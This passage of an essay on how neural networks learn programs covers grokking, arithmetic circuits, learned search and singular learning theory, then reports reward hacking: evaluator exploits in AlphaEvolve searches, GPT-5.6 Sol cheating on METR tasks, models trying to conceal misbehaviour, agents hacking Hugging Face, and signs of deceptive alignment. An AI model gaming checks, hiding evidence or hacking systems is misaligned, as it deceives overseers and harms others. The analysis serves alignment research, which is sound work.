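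Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced its scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut it by 70 per cent. When they blocked the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the hidden units affect the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. This is unusually good evidence, because the network works better when the researchers' description replaces part of it.

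### Why the network stopped memorising

Memorising and calculating fit the training pairs almost equally well, so the fit can't explain why the network switched from one to the other. Nanda's group also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and tracked its effect by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies and then without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular procedure, but its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. Those results jumped in the last phase, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Gradual progress led to the sudden improvement, as it did with the parities that Barak's group studied.

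Weight decay favoured the solution that is shorter to describe here, although it doesn't measure description length. Nanda's networks never generalised without it or some other form of regularisation. But weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because one run reported by Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97, used none. That network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, and nearly all the examples it hadn't trained on right after about a million. Power and colleagues found that noise in the training steps also helps, and suggest that it may lead to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

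Power's group also tried rules that are about as short to write as addition, and the network failed to learn some of them. It learned to divide *x* by *y* when *y* is odd and subtract *y* from *x* when *y* is even. But it did not learn *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Length-first enumeration would reach that formula quite early. A short program may therefore be necessary for this kind of generalisation, but it is not sufficient.

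### One function, several programs

Networks that learn the same task from the same data don't always learn the same procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the method described above, which the researchers call the Clock. The other had constant attention, which makes it hard to multiply the cosines and sines of the two inputs. It instead averaged the two points on the circle and used the direction of the midpoint to find the answer. The researchers call this the Pizza, because each answer has its own pair of slices.

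The Pizza works poorly for numbers opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, in which different pairs are nearly opposite. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

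Opt might return either method, because they produce the same answers. Gradient training tended to produce one rather than the other, and a modest change in the architecture altered that tendency. How different the methods are depends on the level of description, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single abstract algorithm.

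A network may also look untidy because researchers are describing it at the wrong level. Furman borrows a thought experiment about neuroscientists who study a games console's microprocessor by measuring and disabling single transistors. They would find transistors that help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound, and might conclude that the chip had no orderly program. Furman thinks researchers who look at single units in a network may be making the same mistake.

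Multiplication modulo a prime seems to have been such a case. Earlier analyses had found a dense jumble of frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the method of analysis. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5, and multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents. A network can therefore place the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and use the Clock. Anyone who looks for regularities in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 will see a mess. (Power's group had already pointed out that, with arbitrary symbols, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo *p* is the same task as adding modulo *p* − 1.)

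This shows that Furman's defence is sometimes right. But if it applied to every untidy network, no inspection could count against his hypothesis, and he accepts that the clean cases alone can't show whether they are typical. One of his clean cases is more realistic than modular addition. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced connections in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and found that its detector for dog heads uses detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same simple edge detectors for many categories, much as different parts of a program can call the same subroutine.

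### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and what they learn looks more like a collection of partial rules than an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models with between 6 and 70 billion weights on problems such as 226 − 68. They found a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units carry the partial rules. For instance, one unit becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range.

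Partial rules can combine to give the exact answer to a subtraction that no single unit performs. If one set of units favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers below 165, then 158 is the only number that all three favour.

In the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the model's performance. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these units to at least one simple rule. When the researchers switched off all the units for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable units on average than those it got right, but in total the units gave the correct answer slightly less support.

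Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a newer Llama, and reached a simpler conclusion. They found that the models represent each number on a kind of helix, which combines a line that rises with its size and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, as in the Clock.

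Their main test was *activation patching*. Suppose a model has processed 23 + 45 and the researchers have saved its internal state at the first number. They then run the model on 61 + 45, paste in the saved state, and measure how far the score for 68 rises. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the full state raised the score by 8.34 points on average in the most effective layer. A copy rebuilt from the nine quantities that define the helix raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where the full state raised the score by 7.86 points and the helix raised it by 5.16, less than a generic summary of the same size did.

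The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 needs the sum's position in a cycle of ten, which the helix provides. The models may well store numbers in an orderly way and then use many overlapping rules to get the answer. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as one part of a larger mechanism. They also warn that people chose the categories of rule, so their account may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

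GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100 right, so whatever mechanism the older models use, it isn't an exact algorithm. The newer Llama got 98 per cent right. If training had returned the shortest program consistent with correct arithmetic, neither model would make mistakes. The evidence fits the critic's "simple-ish" solution better than it fits the output of an ideal search.

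### Networks that have learned to search

Inner optimizers require more than an orderly procedure, because they have to carry out a search. Several teams have found partial examples.

The simplest example comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. They gave small transformers a few examples of a relationship and had them predict the next value. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the rule to fit is *y* = *wx*. If *w* starts at zero, one gradient step of size 0.2 on half the squared error gives *w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. Adding up the known values of *y*, each multiplied by its own *x*, by 3 and by 0.2, gives the same number. A simplified attention layer can compute this kind of weighted sum. When von Oswald's group trained such layers by ordinary gradient descent, the resulting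 weights either matched this construction or produced very similar predictions.

Leela Chess Zero, which was built to play chess rather than for this kind of research, normally combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network by itself. They trained a simple classifier to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state, and it was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where the network identified a single best line. A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so they also altered the internal state. Changes at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. This is evidence of looking ahead along one promising line, but it does not show that the network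 compares many lines.

The closest match is an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planner. They could read the routes it planned to push the boxes along from its internal state. When they wrote a different route into that state, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before a move. The researchers compare the agent's method to a search that extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

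These results show that gradient descent can produce a working search procedure instead of settling for rules of thumb, at least in Sokoban. But none of these networks is the dangerous inner optimizer described in the toy models. Von Oswald's transformers minimise error on the examples they are given and start afresh with the next set. The chess and Sokoban networks plan to win the games they were trained on. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond the current game and an understanding of the training process, and the experiments give no evidence of either. They also don't show how training would produce a goal different from the one the network was trained for.

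### What counts as a program in a space of weights

Furman says that turning his hypothesis into a theory requires solving two problems. The first is to define a program in a continuous space of weights. Programs are discrete, and changing one character can alter everything they do, whereas a network's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights. For example, a network might multiply a subroutine's output by a weight *u* and add the result to its answer. It uses the subroutine when *u* is 1 and not when *u* is 0, but there is no obvious value in between at which one program becomes the other.

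At *u* = 0, however, the weights inside the subroutine no longer affect the output, so they can change freely. Mathematicians call such a point *degenerate*, and Furman thinks degeneracy is the clue to what a program is in a network. A network with many ineffective weights acts like a smaller network.

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy with a number called the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. For a network with two weights and the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², these settings form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *w*₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε a hundred times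 smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. In a network with *d* weights, λ is *d*/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and degeneracy makes it smaller.

In Bayesian learning, λ acts much like description length. With *n* training examples, a solution and its surroundings get a weight of roughly exp(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ), where *L* is the average loss per example. If two solutions fit 10,000 examples equally well and one has a λ that is lower by 5, that one gets 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, times as much weight. Because λ describes a region of weight space rather than a function, two networks that give the same answers can have different values of λ. Furman's middle level requires this sort of quantity.

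The mathematician Daniel Murfet had pointed out years earlier, in *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (dmurfet, 2018), that we have good mathematical theories of programs but no proper theory of spaces of programs. One of his two examples of a nontrivial space of programs is built from Turing machines. An ordinary Turing machine follows a table of instructions, such as "if you read a 1, write a 0 and move right". If each entry is instead a set of probabilities, say 90 per cent for moving right and 10 per cent for moving left, the table becomes a point in a continuous space. Ordinary machines are the points where every probability is 0 or 1. The loss varies smoothly across this space, so it has a gradient.

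James Clift, Murfet and James Wallbridge used this idea in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) to treat programs as degenerate points of such a space. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Murfet and Will Troiani connected the shape of the loss around a machine to how errors spread through its computation. For example, an error in an instruction that the machine never reaches doesn't change the output, so the loss is flat in that direction. They showed that the loss can have different shapes around two machines that compute the same function, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one of them. This makes the distinction between program and function precise for Turing machines, though not yet for large neural networks.

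### How small steps could find a program

The second problem is to explain how local steps find good programs so much faster than any known approximation of Solomonoff induction. Singular learning theory doesn't explain this directly, because its main results concern Bayesian learning. Furman suggests a separate reason why gradient descent might favour degenerate solutions. A weight that has no effect on the output has no gradient, and the gradient is small near such a point, so it is hard for training to leave. But he concedes that gradient descent and Bayesian learning must differ, since a Bayesian learner can find a pseudorandom function that no efficient training method will find.

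Furman therefore looks for the answer in the parameter-function map. Random-sampling experiments have already shown that this map favours simple functions in small networks, but he is interested in the paths it provides between functions. Common losses, such as squared error, are bowl-shaped when plotted over functions instead of weights, so a network that could move straight from its current function to the target would go downhill all the way. Whether it can do so depends on the map. He conjectures that programs with parts in common lie close together, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones. If so, training could add one part at a time instead of working through a list of candidates.

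Furman calls this speculative. It agrees well with the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, which networks learn term by term. It is harder to reconcile with the results from Power's transformers, which learned addition and other formulas made of sums and products but did not learn *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*. A theory of which programs lie close together would have to explain the difference.

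## What large AI systems show about optimizing a measured objective

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks small enough for researchers to analyze in detail or train thousands of times, which nobody can do with leading language models. But developers optimize these models for measured scores on an enormous scale, so we can compare their methods with a call to Opt and see whether the results go wrong in the ways the toy model predicts.

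### Many objectives in a row

Large language models first learn to predict text, through gradient steps that raise the probability the model gives to each next token in a huge collection of documents. Anthropic describes the later training of Claude Opus 4.7 only as "substantial post-training" towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists four further stages for a model with about 250 billion weights. The developers first train it to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning on technical tasks whose answers a program can check. Next, they train twelve specialist models from the resulting model, in areas such as coding and office work. Finally, they use the specialists to train a single model through *on-policy distillation*, in which that model generates its own answers and training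 moves its probability for each token towards a specialist's.

| Stage | What the objective rewards | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Text prediction** | A high probability for the next token | Existing documents |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | A high probability for each token of an example answer | Example answers |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Answers that earn a high reward | A checking program, a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge |
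| **Distillation** | Agreement with a teacher on the student's own answers | Specialist models |

This pipeline contains at least sixteen optimization runs if each specialist counts as one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that merges only two experts, one trained for long practical tasks and one for alignment. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes another that combines experts in seven areas and then does more reinforcement learning.

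Opt maximizes a single U, but in these pipelines the objective changes several times, and each stage starts from weights that an earlier one produced. The final model may therefore not be the best possible by any of the objectives, so anyone who argues from "the highest-scoring program" has to specify which score they mean. These pipelines also turn the predictor itself into the policy, whereas Christiano's two-call benchmark uses one program to predict and another to act. The policy therefore starts with many habits of the people whose text it learned to predict.

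A model's starting point can determine whether later stages of training work at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the same GRPO recipe greatly improved the reasoning of a Qwen model but failed entirely on a Llama model. The guide's explanation is that Qwen had already seen a lot of text with worked reasoning and sometimes checked and corrected itself, so reinforcement learning had something to strengthen. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose GRPO draws 16 answers to each question. If the model is right one time in ten, at least one of the 16 is right 81 per cent of the time, and training can make answers like it more likely. If the model is right one time in a thousand, that happens for only 1.6 per cent of questions. When all 16 fail equally, the model learns nothing from the question. Opt has no starting point and would find the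 right answer in either case.

Models also supply part of the objective for other models. The Solar specialists come from the same base model and then act as teachers, which resembles Christiano's idea that local search could use the current model to shape its next objective. However, a model that acts as a judge can be wrong. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only tasks that a program can check, partly to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

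### Program search with a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to Opt than these pipelines do, because it searches over discrete programs for one that scores well on a function the user wrote. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the search as a loop. The user provides the evaluation function and a starting program, with the parts that may change marked. The system picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration from its database, and puts them into a prompt for a language model, which proposes an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that it spends little compute on bad programs. The system then stores the program with its score and repeats the loop.

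AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice, first to blocks and then within them, gives 49 for the 4×4 case. VentureBeat reports that a scheduling rule evolved by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and Novikov and colleagues used the system to speed up the training of the language model it runs on. Google has offered it for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026, according to Beyer (2026).

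Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve more widely, on 67 mathematical problems, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of proposed programs are enough for AlphaEvolve. For a program of 200 lines with 40 characters each, which is 64,000 bits at 8 bits per character, Opt would take as much compute as 64,000 runs of the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can therefore use less compute than Opt, leaving aside what the language model uses, but it lacks Opt's guarantee.

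The lack of a guarantee matters in practice. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a local search in the space of programs, and found that it sometimes does poorly when the score doesn't change gradually. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A count of touching cylinders doesn't change until two of them meet, so a score based on the distances between them worked better. In another problem, AlphaEvolve didn't find a set in finite geometry of the best known size until the mathematicians told it that one existed, and then it found several. Opt would give the same answer with or without the hint, and would work as well with a score that jumps from 0 to 1 as with a smooth one.

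Much of the search may take place inside the language model, as it did with the programs that GPT-5 wrote for Singhal and colleagues. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking a model for many independent solutions can often match an evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for this kind of search, to look for rules that decide which of a language model's stored data about past tokens to delete when memory is short. The search never moved far from its starting point. Four runs of 500 steps each started from a rule based on one set of signals, and none reached a different set that the researchers already knew to be better, even with more varied proposals and larger populations. The researchers acknowledge that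 a stronger language model might have found the better set.

AlphaEvolve also produces literal inner optimizers. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a "search mode" in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score is the quality of the object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. This supports the old suspicion that selecting programs for performance may favour programs that search, although here the users asked for them. It doesn't support the fear that such programs have hidden goals, because each one searches for the object its user wanted and then stops.

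### Flaws in the evaluator

In the toy model, Opt selects only for score, so a strong search will exploit flaws in U. Users of AlphaEvolve ran into this repeatedly. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians behind the 67 problems, gave an example in a November 2025 blog post. The team wanted polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Their checking program allowed tiny differences between the distances to account for rounding errors, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place. If four corners lie within a thousandth of a unit of one another, their distances from any fifth corner differ by at most a thousandth.

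In the search for a deletion rule, each rule was supposed to delete the data for 88 per cent of the tokens. Two of the four runs produced rules that scored 95.6 on a test of reading long texts, compared with 95.7 for a model that deletes nothing. These scores were suspiciously good, and the researchers found that both rules kept every token. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and returned only the top of the list. The language model had removed the instruction that cut the list, and the evaluator did not check how many tokens were kept. After the researchers repaired them, the rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.5 of the best rule the team already had.

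*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in an evolutionary search, a program with an inflated score tends to become the parent of many others, so the trick that inflated its score spreads until further search is pointless. The user then has to repair the evaluator and start again. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months revising their goals and constraints before it reliably gave valid solutions. Christiano's definition takes U as given, but much of these users' work was finding the right U.

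Such a search can evolve prompts as well as programs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising results in machine learning, including one from Mikayel Samvelyan. His team searched for prompts that would lead a language model to give unsafe answers, and scored each prompt by how confidently a second model classified the answer as unsafe. The search found many prompts that instead made the second model mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. Because the collection consists of surprises, we can't use it to estimate how common such failures are, but it does show that they occur with several kinds of search.

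### Reward hacking by trained models

Gradient training also exploits flaws in its objective. Dharna and colleagues retell an early case from Christiano's team at OpenAI, which had trained a language model to write text that a reward model would rate as positive. The team trained it too long, and it began to steer every story towards a wedding party. Once it ended a story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano attributed this to a weak sentiment model rating weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so that a wedding scores highest however the story begins. Opt would presumably have produced something similar, perhaps a stranger text with an even higher score.

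More recent judges are much better at reading text, but models still exploit them. *Gaia2* (2026) used a language model to help decide whether an agent had completed its tasks, and trained the agent on those verdicts. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

Even an exact checking program can reward the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Suppose the rule is that trains with a short carriage go east. A checker that only compares labels will also accept a list stating that trains 1, 4 and 7 go east, even though the list contains no rule. To distinguish the list from the rule, the checker must also test them on new trains.

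Opt would always return the most rewarding exploit available, but a trained model can learn only exploits it encounters in its own attempts. A developer therefore needs to know which flaws the model is likely to encounter during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known weaknesses of language-model judges a model exploits when trained against a particular judge.

Reward hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of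 any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, at least 24 times as long. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because for several of the longest tasks no data remained. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and on other evidence it judged the model's software skills to be close to those of its best rivals. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

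GPT-5.6 Sol was not being trained on METR's scores during this test, so its tendency to cheat presumably came from earlier training. The toy model has no counterpart to this. Each call to Opt starts afresh, so an exploit it finds for one U gives us no information about the string it will return for another. In a trained model, the same weights handle every task, and what the model learns on one task can affect how it does the others. Anthropic reported a worrying example in November 2025, in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and sometimes pretended to be aligned. The researchers had deliberately taught it about ways to cheat beforehand, so the study shows that this can happen but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

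Trained models also respond to instructions in a way that Opt does not. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that could not be passed honestly, it tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, according to a summary on the website allthings.how. An instruction not to cheat reduced this to 12.5 per cent. The same instruction reduced the rate for Opus 4.6 only from 45 to 37.5 per cent. Cheating improved the test score as much with the instruction as without it, so a model that only maximized its score would have ignored the instruction.

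Such failures can have consequences outside a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together over several days to hack another company, Hugging Face.

### Signs of deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment requires a system to understand its training and behave well to protect a lasting goal, which cheating alone does not require. Researchers have seen parts of this. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings that testers had hidden among documents on programming and careers, and said that somebody might have put it there to test its attention. METR saw much more extensive reasoning about the test in GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic found that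 Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes worked out during training how its answers would be graded, and that in a small share of cases this reasoning appeared only in the network's internal activity.

These are signs that current models understand something about how people test and train them, and that they sometimes hide what they have done. These signs are not evidence that the models' good behaviour serves a lasting goal. A model may conceal a cheat just because concealed cheats earned more reward in training. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the failures were open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious ones, such as a systematic pursuit of power.

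An older experiment shows how easily we can read too much into behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Wilke and others of small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researchers wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so they tested each mutant separately and removed any that was faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway. Some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the inputs used in the test, so they survived and went back to copying quickly. Selection alone can explain this behaviour, even though it looks just like deceptive alignment from the outside and Dharna and colleagues write of the programs' "understanding of the test". The test removed fast mutants unless they happened to stop copying on its inputs.

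A language model that behaves well only when tested might have been selected in the same blind way, might have reasoned its way to the behaviour, or might be imitating stories about AI systems that do this. These causes would call for different remedies, and a record of what the model did won't always distinguish them. METR has therefore proposed that independent investigators examine causes as well as events. One question The Decoder lists from the proposal is whether investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it.

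A flaw in an objective can go unnoticed because the optimizer never exploits it. All four searches for a deletion rule used an evaluator with the same missing check, and exploiting it gave a score of 95.6. The two runs that never found the exploit ended with legitimate rules that scored 28.9 and 20.6. Someone who saw only those two runs would have had no reason to suspect the evaluator. Similarly, if a language model produces some exploit once in a million answers, a training run with 160,000 answers has only about a 15 per cent chance of ever rewarding it. Opt would find it on the first call. An optimizer that has caused no trouble while weak may therefore become dangerous when its developers give it more compute, even if the objective stays the same.

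As models become more capable, a fall in observed cheating becomes harder to interpret. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they may have learned to evade detection. Training may have removed the tendency to cheat, or only the cheating that people can detect. METR thinks that testing a finished model before its release can't distinguish these two cases, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

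## Why researchers study simple models before practical systems

Questions about Opt are easier to answer than questions about a large AI model, because everything Opt does follows from a one-line definition. But Opt is imaginary, so the answers are useful only if they help us understand the systems that companies train.

### The case for an easier problem

Christiano started with Opt because it is simpler than gradient training, and so easier to analyse, and because it never misses the best solution. If a trained network gives false answers, the objective may be wrong, or it may be right but training got stuck. With Opt, the fault must lie in the objective or the data it uses.

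Christiano also thought the toy problem was worth studying even if nobody could solve it. In his work on alignment, he looks for either a strategy that keeps working as AI systems become more capable or a clear argument that there isn't one. Researchers can practise making such arguments on an impossible toy problem, and they may also learn what a solution to the real problem has to look like. For example, *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes two reporters that even perfect human labels can't separate, so researchers know they need something other than more labels of the same kind. Christiano also wanted to find out whether impossibility results would be strong enough to guide anyone's decisions or persuade a sceptic.

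In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano described another deliberate simplification, which is to assume that no single decision can do much harm. Developers can then keep retraining the system on its latest mistakes, so a good reward function is enough to get a good result in the end, even if the system behaves badly for a while. This works for a robot that might drop a box but not for one that could start a war. Christiano does not claim that the simplified problem covers everything, but he finds a definite special case easier to work on than a vaguely described goal.

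### A failure story for every proposal

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explained how he uses such cases. He calls an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on what networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. He would rather have a training method that works however those facts turn out. He therefore alternates between thinking of a method and inventing a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. He rejects the method if the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely.

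Ordinary human feedback fails if an AI can fool the people who rate its plans, as with the diamond in the vault. Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants, but it fails in a different hypothetical case. There, gradient descent finds a model of the world by searching through a huge number of candidates, and nobody can split this search into pieces the assistants could handle. People would then have to trust the resulting model blindly, or do without it and lose to their competitors.

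A third proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches only for models of the world that a person can understand with help. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates atoms and reads its data off the simulation. Any further statement about people or cameras would make the explanation longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out. When he examined this story, he found a contradiction, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. This relieved him only briefly, because the same problem arises if the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but alien to us.

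He expected this method to be fast, since it often takes less work to think of one way a technique could fail than to measure how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a technique with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. Even if the search failed, he thought it would probably find simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable.

The search makes sense only if some technique might work in every story, and Christiano's confidence in this came largely from intuition. In the discussion, he compared a misaligned AI to a computer that begins sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger after she opens a malicious file. Software is vulnerable to this unless programmers take precautions, but we expect them to be able to rule it out. Another commenter pointed out that bridges rarely collapse on the day they open, even though most possible designs would.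 A critic replied that nobody can yet sketch an AI equivalent of a bridge that stays up. This is fair, but it doesn't show that no such design exists.

### Rockets and chess

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, also argued for studying simple problems, but for a different purpose. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that in 2015 Nate Soares described MIRI's guiding question as what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For example, if people don't know how to build a safe AI even with unlimited computing power, more computing power alone won't solve the problem.

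Soares illustrated this with the history of chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a fraud, because no machine could play the game. It was a fraud, with a man inside, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly on an unlimited computer. It works backwards from finished games and counts a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, so nobody could run the procedure, but it gave engineers something to approximate. Shannon suggested looking a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked in much the same way.

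Chess is a favourable example because its rules define checkmate exactly, so Shannon needed only a way to reach it. In alignment, the goal itself is hard to write down, and there may be no short procedure to find.

A 2018 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about rockets, in a world where nobody has discovered Newton's physics. Some people there want to reach the moon by building better rockets. A group of mathematicians first want to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round planet forever. The cannonball is only a simplified case, but people who can't solve it don't know where to point a rocket either.

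Ngo notes that the character who speaks for Yudkowsky keeps warning against linking MIRI's research directly to its applications. MIRI hoped to become less confused about intelligence, and expected useful methods to come later, if at all. Christiano instead wanted a training method that companies could use at little extra cost, and he invented toy cases to rule out candidate methods.

### Which way the inference runs

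The cannonball also helps show which conclusions carry over from a simple problem to a hard one. On an airless planet with the Earth's size and gravity, a cannonball needs a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second to orbit just above the ground. A real rocket must also push through air and fight gravity as it climbs, which typically uses up more than another kilometre per second. A rocket that can't reach 7.9 kilometres per second therefore can't orbit the real Earth, but one that can only just reach it would orbit the airless planet and still fall back to the real one.

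If any solution to a hard problem would also solve an easier one, failure on the easier problem is a warning about the hard one. Success on the easier problem carries over only if the assumptions behind it hold in the real case.

Aligning gradient training may be easier than aligning Opt. Amplification, for instance, relies on a current network to judge each small change, and a single call to Opt doesn't provide one. Even if someone proved that nobody can align Opt, people might still be able to align gradient training, which is why Christiano called such a proof only slightly bad news.

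Success with Opt does not guarantee success with training either. A safe design might rely on Opt to find any input on which a policy misbehaves. If gradient descent replaces Opt, it can miss such inputs, and the same design might accept a dangerous policy.

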